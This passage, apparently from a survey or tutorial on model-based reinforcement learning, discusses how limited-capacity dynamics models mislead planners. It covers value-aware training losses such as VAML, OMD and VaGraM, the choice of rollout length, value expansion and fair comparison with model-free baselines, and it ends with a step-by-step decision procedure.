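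The cause was faulty data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, and the model learned a mixture of the two. Training on corrected positions raised success to 82%. The case shows how a search exploits a systematic error, but it isn't evidence about model size.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found that gradient-based search exploited DINO-WM in a maze while CEM hardly did. This is compatible with the study by Tian and colleagues, which also found that CEM lost no solved problems with this model in a maze task, so the risk depends on the task as well as the search. Agrawal and colleagues then tried retraining the model on the real outcomes of its own plans and, separately, on stored transitions with small changes chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible.

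| Success with replanning | Maze | Two rooms | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, original model | 68% | 80% | 76% |
| Retrained on outcomes of its plans | 88% | 80% | 76% |
| Retrained on altered transitions | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| CEM, original model | 92% | 82% | 92% |

Data from the states that the planner visits thus helped on only one of the three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the failures to the predicted cost changing unevenly with the actions, an unevenness that the altered transitions smooth out. They did not vary the model's size, so limited capacity could also have contributed.

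Success rates with replanning can hide how often a single search goes wrong. In Tian and colleagues' two-room task, CEM reached 88% success by its second plan, partly because the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse. They suggest carrying out the plan from every round on about 50 separate problems to see whether longer search helps or hurts.

One remedy for planners that fail this test is to add a small network that infers the actions from consecutive predicted states, and to penalise plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76% without replanning, and in a cube task from 70% to 81% with replanning. It did not significantly help planners that already passed, and with one model, success at pushing a block fell from 67% to 52%. The check detects predicted movements that do not fit the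 actions. A model that leaves out a wall would probably pass, because a step to the right through the wall looks like any other step to the right.

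## Training a small model on what matters for values

Most of the remedies so far leave the dynamics model unchanged and limit the harm its errors do. A model that is too small will make errors however the agent trains it, but the training loss determines where those errors occur.

Suppose a room contains a light that goes on and off at alternate steps, and a door that opens for one step when the agent turns a key, which happens in 1 of every 100 stored transitions. The model can learn only one of these two rules and must predict an average for the other variable. Ignoring the light gives a squared error of 0.25 and ignoring the door gives 0.0099, so training with least squares favors the light. Maximum likelihood does too, because ignoring the light lowers the log-likelihood by 0.69 per step and ignoring the door lowers it by only 0.056. If all reward lies behind the door, a model that learns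 the light rule is useless for planning, while one that learns the door rule is as good as a perfect model despite its larger prediction error. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation would make the two squared errors equal, but adding a second light on the same schedule would double the error from ignoring the light rule, so training would favor that rule again.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, the likelihood of a model's one-step predictions did not always correlate with how well the agent controlled the system.

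### Choosing a model by the return it produces

*Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes* (Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, 2013) had already used the most direct remedy, which is to pick the model whose policy earns the most reward. Its algorithm moves one model parameter up or down, computes the best policy for each version of the model, estimates what each policy would earn in reality, and keeps the version with the highest estimate. To estimate a policy's return, the algorithm begins at the start state, finds the stored transition closest to the current state and the policy's action, moves to the next state recorded in that transition, and repeats. The estimate therefore uses real outcomes instead of the model's predictions, which may be wrong.

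One test used a cart-pole task with a wind that pushes the pole down. The model had three parameters (the two masses and the length of the pole), and no setting of them could reproduce the wind. An episode lasted at most 500 steps, with a reward of up to 1 per step. The average returns after 10,000 training episodes were as follows:

| Wind force | Most likely model | Model chosen by return | True model |
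|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 449 | 457 | 464 |
| 0.1 | 453 | 446 | 464 |
| 0.2 | 185 | 390 | 447 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 283 | 384 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 235 | 278 |

More data did not improve the most likely model's return. At a wind force of 0.2, the return was 171 after both 50 and 20,000 episodes.

In another test, a car had to climb out of a valley, and some of the data came from a second valley with different dynamics that a good policy never enters. The maximum-likelihood model had to fit both valleys, and its policy never reached the goal. When a small unmodelled rock also lay in the way, removing the irrelevant data by hand brought the return to −182. Choosing the model by return gave −123 without this help, the same as the true model.

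Joseph and colleagues also balanced a real plate in flowing water, using the equations of an ordinary cart-pole as the model. With 45 minutes of data, the policy from the most likely model kept the plate upright for 0.8 seconds on average. The policy from the model chosen by return kept it upright for the full 10 seconds in all ten trials.

The gains are large, but the models had only two or three parameters. The search requires a complete round of planning for every candidate, so it is impractical for a neural network with thousands of weights. The estimated returns also become unreliable where the stored data has gaps.

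### When two models are equivalent

A network needs a loss it can follow by gradient descent, and that requires a definition of the errors that matter. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman update, which computes new values from old ones. For a policy $\pi$ and a value function $v$ it is

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma v(s')\big],$$

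where the policy chooses the action and the model supplies the reward and next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. In the room above, the model that knows only about the door is equivalent to the environment for every value function that ignores the light.

Adding policies or functions to the sets leaves fewer equivalent models, and if the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model qualifies. With 100 states and 4 actions, the space of possible transition models has 39,600 dimensions. If a model must give correct updates for ten linearly independent value functions and all policies, the space of equivalent models still has up to 36,000 dimensions, by a bound that Grimm and colleagues prove. One of these many models may fit into a small network.

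A model that is right for several value functions is also right for all their weighted sums. If the agent's values are linear in 20 features of the state, the model therefore only has to predict the average next value of each feature. This is close to an earlier result by Wan and colleagues that expectation models lose nothing when values are linear.

Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can miss an equivalent model even when the small model class contains one, as it does in the room with the door. They also compared maximum likelihood with value-equivalent training on data from random actions. They limited capacity on a four-room grid and on Catch by forcing every predicted distribution to be a combination of a few shared patterns, and on a cart-pole task by putting a similar restriction on the layers of a neural network. Value-equivalent training led to better policies in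 both grid tasks, especially with the tightest limits, and also did better on the cart-pole.

### The value-aware loss

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski had turned a similar idea into a training loss in 2017. For a value function $V$, true dynamics $p$ and model $\hat p$, the value-aware loss is

$$\mathcal L_V=\mathbb E_{(s,a)}\Big[\big(\mathbb E_{p}[V(s')]-\mathbb E_{\hat p}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

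This loss compares the average value of the next state under the real dynamics and under the model, and no other difference between them affects it. If an open door is worth 10 more than a closed one, ignoring the door adds 0.99 to the loss, while ignoring the light adds nothing.

But the agent doesn't know the right $V$ while it is still learning, so the 2017 version takes the worst case over a class of value functions. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) showed that, for a class of value functions that change at a limited rate as the state changes, minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In a deterministic environment with a deterministic model, the Wasserstein distance is the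 distance between the predicted and the real next state. If that distance is Euclidean, the worst-case loss is squared error multiplied by a constant, so it has no advantage over squared error. To keep the advantage, one needs a narrower class, or a measure of distance that reflects value, as *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

Farahmand's 2018 version, iterative value-aware model learning (IterVAML), uses the agent's current value estimate as $V$ and updates the model as that estimate changes.

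### Optimal Model Design

*Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues, 2021) pursues the same aim as Joseph and colleagues, but with gradients. Its method, Optimal Model Design (OMD), adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the values computed from the model produce a good policy in the real environment.

The model determines the action values $Q^*$, those values determine a policy, and the policy determines the real return. Policy-gradient methods supply the derivative of the return with respect to the policy. OMD replaces the greedy choice with a softmax at a low temperature to make the policy a smooth function of the values. The derivative of $Q^*$ with respect to the model is harder to compute, because $Q^*$ comes from repeating Bellman updates until they converge, and differentiating through all those updates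 would take a lot of computation.

Implicit differentiation avoids this by using only the final result. Write $B^\theta$ for the Bellman update under the model. The final values satisfy $f(\theta,Q)=Q-B^\theta Q=0$. If $\theta$ changes slightly, $Q$ has to change so that $f$ stays at zero, which gives

$$\frac{\partial Q^*}{\partial\theta}=-\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial Q}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}.$$

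For a model with one state, one action and a predicted reward $\theta$, $f=Q-\theta-\gamma Q$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $Q$ is $1-\gamma$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $-1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the formula gives $1/(1-0.9)=10$. This is correct, since a reward of $\theta$ at every step has a discounted sum of $10\,\theta$.

The first experiment used an environment with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Each state-action pair had its own predicted reward and transition parameters, so the model's structure did not limit it. Nikishin and colleagues instead limited its capacity by capping the norm of the parameter vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A low cap keeps predicted rewards near zero and predicted transitions near 50:50. For example, giving one outcome a probability of 0.9 in all four state-action pairs takes a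 norm of at least 3.1. They computed everything exactly, without sampling, so a lack of data could not affect the result. When the cap was too low for the true model, OMD earned a higher return than the most likely model. The paper shows the results only in a plot.

OMD can work with a very small parameter norm because its model includes the rewards. For example, the model could predict 50:50 transitions everywhere, with a reward of 0.05 for the best action in each state and 0 for the other. Its parameter norm would be only 0.07, but at the paper's softmax temperature of 0.01, the agent would pick the best action more than 99% of the time. Such a model stores a policy in its rewards and contains no information about the dynamics.

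### Good returns from a model that predicts badly

OMD needs several approximations when it is used with neural networks. The agent updates its action-value network on the model's predictions, usually one step at a time, and then adjusts the model to reduce the Bellman error (the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation) on real transitions. The method also replaces the inverse matrix in the formula above with the identity. Surprisingly, using the exact inverse brought no significant benefit.

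Nikishin and colleagues tested small models on CartPole, where the maximum return was 500. They gave the dynamics and reward networks two hidden layers of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 units each, and trained for 200,000 steps with 10 random seeds per setting. They trained the action values only on simulated next states and rewards. With small networks, OMD did better than likelihood training, and in one run it reached 500 with a single hidden unit per layer.

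That model predicted almost no change in cart velocity, and its predicted cart positions were unrealistic. The OMD models had a higher squared error than a network with random weights. The one unit in a likelihood-trained model of the same size tracked the changes in cart velocity, but the agent using that model did much worse.

Another test added between 16 and 512 random numbers to the state. As more were added, OMD's returns fell less than those of likelihood training. A version of Grimm and colleagues' method that used five random value functions failed at every noise level. Random value functions presumably depend on the noise as much as on the pole, so matching them doesn't train the model to ignore the noise. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, OMD again did better than likelihood training, both with small models and with added noise, with five runs per setting.

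OMD tended to overestimate action values and needed double Q-learning, a standard correction that uses two value networks. Nikishin and colleagues suspect that a model trained for high returns amplifies the usual overestimation.

### Comparing the two error bounds

The paper also bounds how far the learned action values can be from the best ones. For a model with reward error at most $\epsilon_r$ and transition error at most $\epsilon_p$, and rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the bound is

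$$\frac{\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_p\,r_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For OMD, the bound on the value error is $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between a Bellman update with the real dynamics and one with the model, both applied to the learned values. With $\gamma=0.9$, a maximum reward of 1, no reward error and a transition error of 0.1, the likelihood bound is 4.5, which is almost half the range because no value can exceed 10. With the same $\gamma$, a Bellman error of 0.1 gives an OMD bound of 1.

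These numbers do not rank the methods, because the two errors measure different things. The transition error adds up differences in probability, while the Bellman error is in units of value. A lemma in the same paper connects them. A transition error of 0.1 can cause a Bellman error of up to

$$\frac{0.9\times0.1\times1}{2\times(1-0.9)}=0.45,$$

and putting 0.45 into the OMD bound gives 4.5 again. The likelihood bound is thus the OMD bound with a worst-case guess in place of the measured Bellman error. The guess is pessimistic if the model's mistakes lead to states of similar value, which is where value-aware training tries to put them.

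The shorter bound also holds for a model trained by likelihood, if someone measures its Bellman error. Nikishin and colleagues argue that OMD uses limited capacity better because it reduces this error directly. That is plausible, but the bound depends on the largest error over all states and actions, and training only reduces an average over those in the stored data.

### Value estimates that are wrong early on

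A value-aware loss relies on value estimates, which are poor early in training, and the harm can be more than a temporary loss of accuracy. IterVAML does not penalize a predicted state if its estimated value matches that of the real next state, even when the agent has never visited the predicted state and its estimate is arbitrary. When the value estimates change, the two values no longer match, and the model's output may be far from any sensible prediction.

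In their 2022 work on value gradients, Voelcker and colleagues trained models of a pendulum against a series of value functions saved from a model-free agent. A network with 16 hidden units fitted the first value function under the value-aware loss but diverged quickly once the value function changed, while a linear model remained stable.

Their alternative, VaGraM, uses the value function only at real next states. It measures how steeply the estimated value changes there in each number of the state, and weights the squared prediction errors accordingly:

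$$\sum_i\sum_j\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s'_i)\Big)^2\big(\hat s'_{i,j}-s'_{i,j}\big)^2.$$

Here $i$ runs over stored transitions and $j$ over the numbers in the state. If the value changes by 5 per unit of angle and by 0.1 per unit of position, an error of 0.2 adds 1.0 to the loss when it is in the angle and 0.0004 when it is in the position. Each error counts separately, so a large error in one number cannot cancel a large error in another.

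However, the gradient only estimates the effect of small model errors on value. In the earlier wall example, the agent pushes and stays on the near side, where moving one step changes the value by about 0.008. The model predicts that the agent ends up on the far side, where the value is higher by 0.106. If the value function is accurate on both sides, the gradient at the real state underestimates the squared value error by a factor of more than 100. VaGraM could therefore give this transition very little weight, although it is the one that misleads the agent.

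In tests on Hopper, Voelcker and colleagues shrank the networks from four layers of 200 units to three layers of 64, and then to two layers of 64. Likelihood training broke down at the smallest size, but VaGraM lost almost no performance over 16 runs. VaGraM also performed much better than likelihood training when the state included 15 irrelevant numbers. With 20, neither method could keep the robot stable, because the value function itself could no longer distinguish relevant numbers from irrelevant ones.

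### New policies and new tasks

Value equivalence holds only for the chosen policies and value functions, so a model that saves capacity this way is less general. For example, a model that leaves out the light is useless if the reward starts to depend on the light. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a mismatch between the model's training and the agent's needs is often acceptable on a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

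A model can cover new policies more easily than new value functions. With a finite set of actions, a model that gives correct updates for the policies "always take action 1", "always take action 2" and so on does so for every policy, because any policy is a mixture of these in each state. Value functions change as the agent improves, so IterVAML and VaGraM retrain the model on the latest estimate, which works only if the training keeps up with the changes. If the reward changes, the agent may have to relearn much of the model. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that OMD models might transfer to new tasks with the same dynamics, but they did not test this, and a model that stores a policy in its rewards would have little to transfer.

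### Uneven gains over likelihood training

With models of ordinary size, value-aware training has a mixed record. Voelcker and colleagues found a bug in their code after publication and reran their 2022 benchmark. In the corrected results, VaGraM matched likelihood training on two simulated robots but was unstable on a third, the four-legged Ant, where the value gradients varied strongly between states. Normalising the value network stabilised VaGraM on Ant but worsened performance on the other two.

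Part of VaGraM's gain on Hopper came from using networks that predict a single next state, whereas the likelihood-trained networks also learned a variance. When Voelcker and colleagues trained small single-prediction networks on squared error, the networks did much better than those with a learned variance, though still worse than VaGraM. In Zaheer's Acrobot control experiment, the learned-variance loss also made plain MVE worse, even with larger networks. Anyone with a small model can try squared error before adopting a more complicated loss.

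Some earlier failures may also come from a flaw in how the loss treats models that sample outcomes. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that comparing one simulated outcome with one real outcome favors models that predict too little variety. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, and the model gives the good outcome a probability of $q$. The expected squared difference is $30+40q$, which is lowest at $q=0$. Training therefore pushes the model to give the good outcome zero probability, even though it has the capacity to represent the correct one. Averaging four simulated outcomes moves the minimum to $q=0.23$, still below the correct 0.3. Estimating the variance from two or more simulated outcomes and subtracting its contribution from the loss corrects the flaw.

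They tested this on 1,000 random problems with 50 states, using models restricted in much the same way as Grimm and colleagues' models. The corrected loss gave more accurate values than either the uncorrected losses or likelihood training, except where the environment was nearly deterministic. The policy was fixed and the rewards were known, so the experiment doesn't show whether the corrected loss would help an agent act better.

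On seven difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, the correction clearly helped the humanoids when the agent used the MuZero loss, which trains the model and the value function together. It made less difference for the dogs. IterVAML, which earlier studies had found unstable, now trained stably. But on the humanoid tasks the agent achieved little unless the model also learned to predict its own internal representation of the next state. This extra loss gives the model something useful to learn before the value estimates are accurate, but it uses some capacity on predictions that may not matter for any decision. These models were not small, so the experiment does not show how a tiny network should divide its capacity between the two losses.

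In the OMD experiments on CartPole and HalfCheetah, Nikishin and colleagues compared ways of training a model but included no model-free agent. OMD trains its model by reducing the Bellman error on real transitions, and Q-learning uses the same data to improve its values directly. Reaching a return of 500 with a one-unit model is striking, but a model-free agent might have reached it sooner.

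## Deciding how far to simulate and whether to use the model at all

Even with a well-trained model, the designer has to choose how many steps to simulate from each real state. Longer rollouts reach states the agent has never stored, but they also give the model's errors more time to grow. The designer can also choose not to simulate at all, since an agent without a model may learn just as fast from the same real experience.

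### One step or a hundred

*The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* (Holland, Talvitie and Bowling, 2018) compares rollout lengths on six Atari games, using a Dyna version of DQN. For every real step, the agent simulated 100 steps, divided into 100 rollouts of one step, 33 of three, 10 of ten, 2 of fifty, or one of 100. All rollouts started from recent real states, and the simulated transitions went into the replay buffer alongside the real ones. Each agent had 100,000 real frames of play, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

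The first model was a perfect copy of the game. Even so, in every game except Seaquest, one-step rollouts did little better than a model-free DQN agent that made 100 times the usual number of updates on its real transitions. Most of the benefit of one-step planning therefore came from the extra updates. Longer rollouts did better than one-step ones in every game and approached the results of DQN with 10 million real frames. Holland and colleagues conclude that a model has to generate unfamiliar experience to be worth using, since a single step from a stored state produces little that isn't already in the buffer.

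When the model was trained beforehand on expert play, rollouts of medium length usually worked best. In Asterix, for example, performance peaked at ten rollouts of ten steps. Results were poor in Space Invaders because the model had trouble predicting bullets, which cover so few pixels that missing them adds little to the squared error. When the agent had to learn the model while playing, planning still consistently beat the extra updates in three of the six games.

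Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, found single steps much more useful. Their method, MBPO, starts many short rollouts from stored states and trains a SAC agent on the results. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively. SAC with as many updates but no simulated data learned only slightly faster than standard SAC, so extra updates alone could not explain MBPO's gains in this case.

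The two studies used different learners, tasks and models, so it is hard to say why they disagree about single steps. The available actions may be part of the reason. A robot's joints can move in infinitely many ways, so even in one simulated step the agent usually tries something that the buffer does not contain. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, and holding one for five frames seldom changes much.

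### When another simulated step is worth taking

Janner and colleagues also bound how far the return in such rollouts can exceed the real return. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the average difference between the predicted and true outcome probabilities under the current policy, at the time step where it is largest. Both lie between 0 and 1. For rollouts of $k$ steps, the bound simplifies to

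$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+k\,\epsilon_m\Big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Longer rollouts reduce the first term because they follow the current policy for longer, but they also add model error. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the bound only if

$$\epsilon_m<\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a policy difference of 0.1, the best rollout length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05, 11 steps for an error of 0.09, and 0 for any error above 0.1.

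Like the MVE bound, this one suggests that a model that is too small may stop being useful as training goes on, here because $\epsilon_\pi$ shrinks as the policy changes less between updates. It is also only a worst-case guide. Another version in the same paper, which estimates the error under the new policy from the error on old data, gave zero as the best rollout length in every case, even though MBPO works well in practice.

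The discount factor also limits how far ahead an agent plans. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when a model is estimated from data, planning with a discount factor lower than the task's own can produce a better policy for the task. Their explanation resembles the usual one for overfitting: a shorter horizon leaves the planner fewer policies to choose from, so it is less likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

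*POMRL* (2022) expresses the planning horizon as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 steps for 0.9. The best planning horizon grows with the amount of data because the loss from estimation error approaches zero as data increases. If the model is too small, some error remains however much data it is trained on, so the best planning horizon may never reach the task's horizon.

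### Why shortening cannot repair the first step

Shortening rollouts works well against errors that start small and grow. Suppose each simulated step makes the existing error 20% larger and adds 0.01 of new error. The error is 0.01 after one step, 0.07 after five and 0.72 after fifteen, so cutting the rollout from fifteen steps to one removes nearly all of it.

In the earlier wall example, the model takes the agent through the wall in a single step, so even a one-step simulation contains the full error. If the agent averages one real target with only one simulated target, its estimate for pushing is $(0.818+0.923)/2$, or 0.871, which is still more than the 0.826 for going round.

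Lowering the discount factor makes this error worse, because a shorter horizon favours whichever route looks shorter. At 0.99, pushing seems to be worth 0.097 more than going round. At 0.9, pushing seems to be worth $0.9^8=0.430$ and going round $0.9^{19}=0.135$, a difference of 0.295. On Acrobot, too, the models with 4 and 16 hidden units did harm at the shortest rollout length Zaheer tested.

*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the rollout length separately for each state, according to how much error rollouts accumulate around that state. A rollout's total error is the error of its next step plus the error of the steps after it, so an agent can learn to estimate it with the same kind of update it uses for values. Choosing the length this way made learning more efficient than both the model-based and the model-free baselines. If the agent has stored some failed pushes, the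 estimated error should be high at the wall, even if every network in an ensemble predicts the same way through.

### What a perfect model would gain

Before building a better model, one would like to know how much a perfect one could help. Palenicek and colleagues studied this for value expansion by replacing the learned model with the physics simulator. They tested rollouts of up to 30 steps on a pendulum, a cart-pole and three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah).

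In the 2022 study, Palenicek and colleagues found that rollouts of up to 5 or 10 steps with the true dynamics helped on most tasks, and that extending them to 20 or 30 steps added little. With a learned model, rollouts longer than 3 to 5 steps lowered performance on most tasks, and at 30 steps the agent could not solve HalfCheetah. They concluded that more accurate models would make value expansion more efficient.

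*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2023) reached a different conclusion on the same five tasks, with nine runs per setting instead of five. Learning with the true dynamics was barely faster than with the learned model, and almost every version of SAC peaked by 5 simulated steps. The contrast with the earlier results suggests that value expansion is sensitive to implementation details.

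*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* found that, across tasks combined, value expansion with the true dynamics raised SAC's final performance by up to about 20%, while the learned model brought no considerable gain. On four simplified Atari games, value expansion did not help DQN even with the true dynamics.

The plateau may occur partly because SAC's own value estimates needed little correction. During one SAC training run, the average target was nearly the same for all rollout lengths. Longer rollouts made the targets much noisier, but noise does not seem to cause the plateau. The plateau also appeared with DDPG, which chooses actions without randomness, and when SAC averaged 30 targets for each update. Changing the discount factor on the pendulum did not affect the plateau either.

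The studies also included Retrace, which builds multi-step targets from stored real sequences and needs no model. Its difficulty is that an older policy chose the stored actions. Retrace therefore multiplies the contribution of later steps by

$$c_t=\prod_{j=1}^{t}\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\pi(a_j|s_j)}{\mu(a_j|s_j)}\Big),$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\mu$ the one that collected the data. If the current policy is half as likely to take the first of these actions and more likely to take the next, both steps get a factor of 0.5. For a greedy agent, the factor drops to zero at the first stored action that it would no longer choose.

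Retrace learned about as fast as value expansion with the learned model and was more stable at long lengths. It was also far cheaper to run. These are the training times on HalfCheetah:

| Steps in the target beyond the first | Value expansion with the true dynamics | Retrace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1 | 3 hours 15 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 5 | 13 hours | 50 minutes |
| 30 | 77 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes |

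The times for value expansion include running the simulator inside the training loop, and a learned network could be faster or slower than that.

### Why these results do not contradict the failures of tiny models

Model accuracy seems not to have been the bottleneck in the Palenicek experiments, since even perfect dynamics added so little. But Zaheer's agents went from failing to learning faster than DQN when their models got more hidden units. The two sets of models differed greatly in size. The learned model in the later Palenicek studies consisted of five networks, each with four hidden layers of 256 units. The connections between those layers alone give each network almost 200,000 parameters, compared with 70 for Zaheer's 4-unit model of Acrobot.

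Palenicek and colleagues (2023) claim only that removing the small errors of current models would bring small improvements, and they state that their results do not mean poor models are harmless. Their results apply to models that already suit the task, while Zaheer's apply to models that fall far short of that. Between the two, performance presumably rises with capacity and then levels off. No study has measured the whole curve on one task with the same agent, using the true dynamics as the upper limit.

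The upper limit also depends on how the agent uses the model. Holland and colleagues' Dyna agent gained a great deal from long rollouts with a perfect model, but DQN with value expansion gained nothing on similar games. Unlike value expansion, Dyna with long rollouts also trains the agent on new states.

### A fair comparison with no model

An agent with a model usually makes many more updates per real step than one without, so gains from the extra updates can be mistaken for gains from the model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports an early example in which Q-learning took 531,000 real steps to find the best policy in a maze and Dyna took 62,000, but Dyna made 3,055,000 updates, almost six times as many as Q-learning. The comparison does not show how well Q-learning would have done if it had made as many updates by replaying stored transitions.

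van Hasselt and colleagues argue that replay should be hard to beat. A model that perfectly reproduces the stored transitions, when used only on those transitions, gives exactly the same updates as replay. An imperfect model used from the same states should therefore not be expected to do better. In a small maze, replay and Dyna-Q improved at a similar rate as the number of updates per real step increased.

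Van Hasselt and colleagues then re-examined the published success of SimPLe, which had learned Atari games from about 100,000 interactions by training its policy entirely inside a learned model of the screen. SimPLe's developers had compared it with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, but Rainbow's settings were meant for 50 million interactions. Van Hasselt's group changed three of those settings so that Rainbow learned after every interaction instead of every fourth, began learning after 1,600 interactions instead of 20,000, and used returns over 20 real steps instead of 3.

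With these changes, Rainbow beat SimPLe in 17 of 26 games. Its median score matched SimPLe's after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% higher after 100,000. Rainbow used 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million simulated ones. The researchers did little tuning, so the model-free agent could probably have done better.

Both agents also need the same amount of real data, including any used to pretrain the model or tune settings such as the temperature of selective MVE.

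The number of runs matters too. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20, the difference between two agents' five-run averages has a standard error of $20\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 12.6. Reducing that error to 5 takes 32 runs of each agent. Several of the studies above used only five or six runs, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a modest improvement.

### Success on one benchmark and failure on another

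*Stealing That Free Lunch* compared MBPO with SAC, which is the same agent without simulated data, on two sets of simulated robots. On six OpenAI Gym tasks, MBPO with one-step rollouts consistently learned faster than SAC. On the DeepMind Control Suite, MBPO ranged from matching SAC to not learning at all. ALM, a method with a different base learner and a model of compact internal states, followed the same pattern. The paper's conclusion says that simulated data lowered performance on all fifteen Control Suite tasks, but MBPO matched SAC on some of them in the detailed results.

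The models were much less accurate on the tasks where MBPO failed. Their error settled well below 25% of the size of the target on the Gym tasks, but stayed above 100% on two Control Suite hopper tasks, which is worse than always predicting zero. A tuning search of 441 runs on two tasks, with between 50 and 800 hidden units per layer, found no setting that worked consistently.

Replacing the learned model with the simulator let MBPO learn on tasks where it had previously failed, though on four of six tasks it still did not consistently beat SAC. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks also helped on some tasks, and on two of them MBPO then outperformed SAC without resets. But SAC with the same resets did better than MBPO on most tasks, so a fix for the model-based agent is worth trying on the model-free one before drawing conclusions about the model.

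In a follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced much of the failure to how MBPO trains its model. One network predicts both the reward and the change in state, which have very different scales on these tasks. On a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, the model learned the rewards so poorly that it predicted rewards near zero. Since 95% of each training batch was simulated, the agent learned that nothing it did earned much reward. Rescaling all the outputs to a similar range corrected the predicted rewards and allowed the agent to improve.

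Predicting the change in the state also gave the model high variance on the humanoid task, and the variance fell sharply when the model predicted the next state directly. Neither correction was enough by itself. With both, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven Control Suite tasks where it had failed by the follow-up's count, and it did as well as before on Gym. A very small network may instead need to predict the change, since it cannot even copy its input.

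Uncertainty estimates did not solve the problem on the humanoid task. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested MACURA, Frauenknecht and colleagues' method, which ends rollouts when its networks' predictions disagree, and M2AC, which filters uncertain transitions and lowers their rewards. Both methods failed until the researchers corrected the underlying model. Doubling the width of the model's layers helped on some tasks, but the paper's main text and appendix differ on which ones. The main text names the four-legged robot, and the appendix names the humanoid.

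The two hopper tasks remained unsolved. Their state includes a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and the model's smooth Gaussian prediction fits such jumps badly. Without the sensor, the corrected agent matched SAC at standing but not at hopping. This looks like model inadequacy caused by the form of the output, so adding hidden units might not fix it.

These failures don't apply to every method that learns from simulated experience. DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a learned model, is among the most sample-efficient methods on the same Control Suite. On Atari, however, it beats the model-free method MR.Q only with a model forty times larger, according to Barkley and Fridovich-Keil.

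### A decision procedure

The following order puts the cheaper tests first and avoids blaming a model's size for problems that have other causes.

1. Tune an agent without a model. Try several updates per real step and multi-step returns from real experience. If it learns fast enough, or if real experience is cheap, use this agent.

2. If a simulator is available, let the agent plan with the true dynamics. If this does not beat the model-free agent, a better learned model is unlikely to help. Try training the value function on simulated states, or a different way of using the model. If neither works, drop the model.

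3. Check how the model trains. Rescale its outputs, compare predicted rewards with real ones, and try squared error in place of a learned variance. Test whether it does better at predicting the next state or the change in the state.

4. Gather more data if the error on held-out episodes is well above the training error and falls as the dataset grows. Collect it in the states where the error is high and the agent has important choices to make.

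5. Enlarge the model if both errors are high and a larger network lowers them. If the larger network is too slow or takes too much memory, train the small one on what matters for values. If size makes no difference, look for missing state information or an unsuitable form of output.

6. Start rollouts from held-out real states, follow the recorded actions, and measure the error after each step. If it is small at first and then grows, shorten the rollouts to the length at which the predictions are still useful. Do not choose the length from the average alone, because a missed wall hardly affects it.

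7. If single steps are already wrong in some states but accurate in most, keep the rollouts and weight their targets. Use a learned variance for errors that come from limited capacity and an ensemble for those that come from a lack of data, and check both against measured errors. Where large errors in the state rarely affect the value, measure the uncertainty in the value target instead. If single steps are wrong almost everywhere, drop the model.

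8. Run the chosen agent against the model-free one with equal real data and enough runs to detect a difference worth having. Continue to the end of training, because a model that helps early can do harm later. If the advantage disappears partway through, switch to real experience at that point. If it never appears, use the model-free agent.
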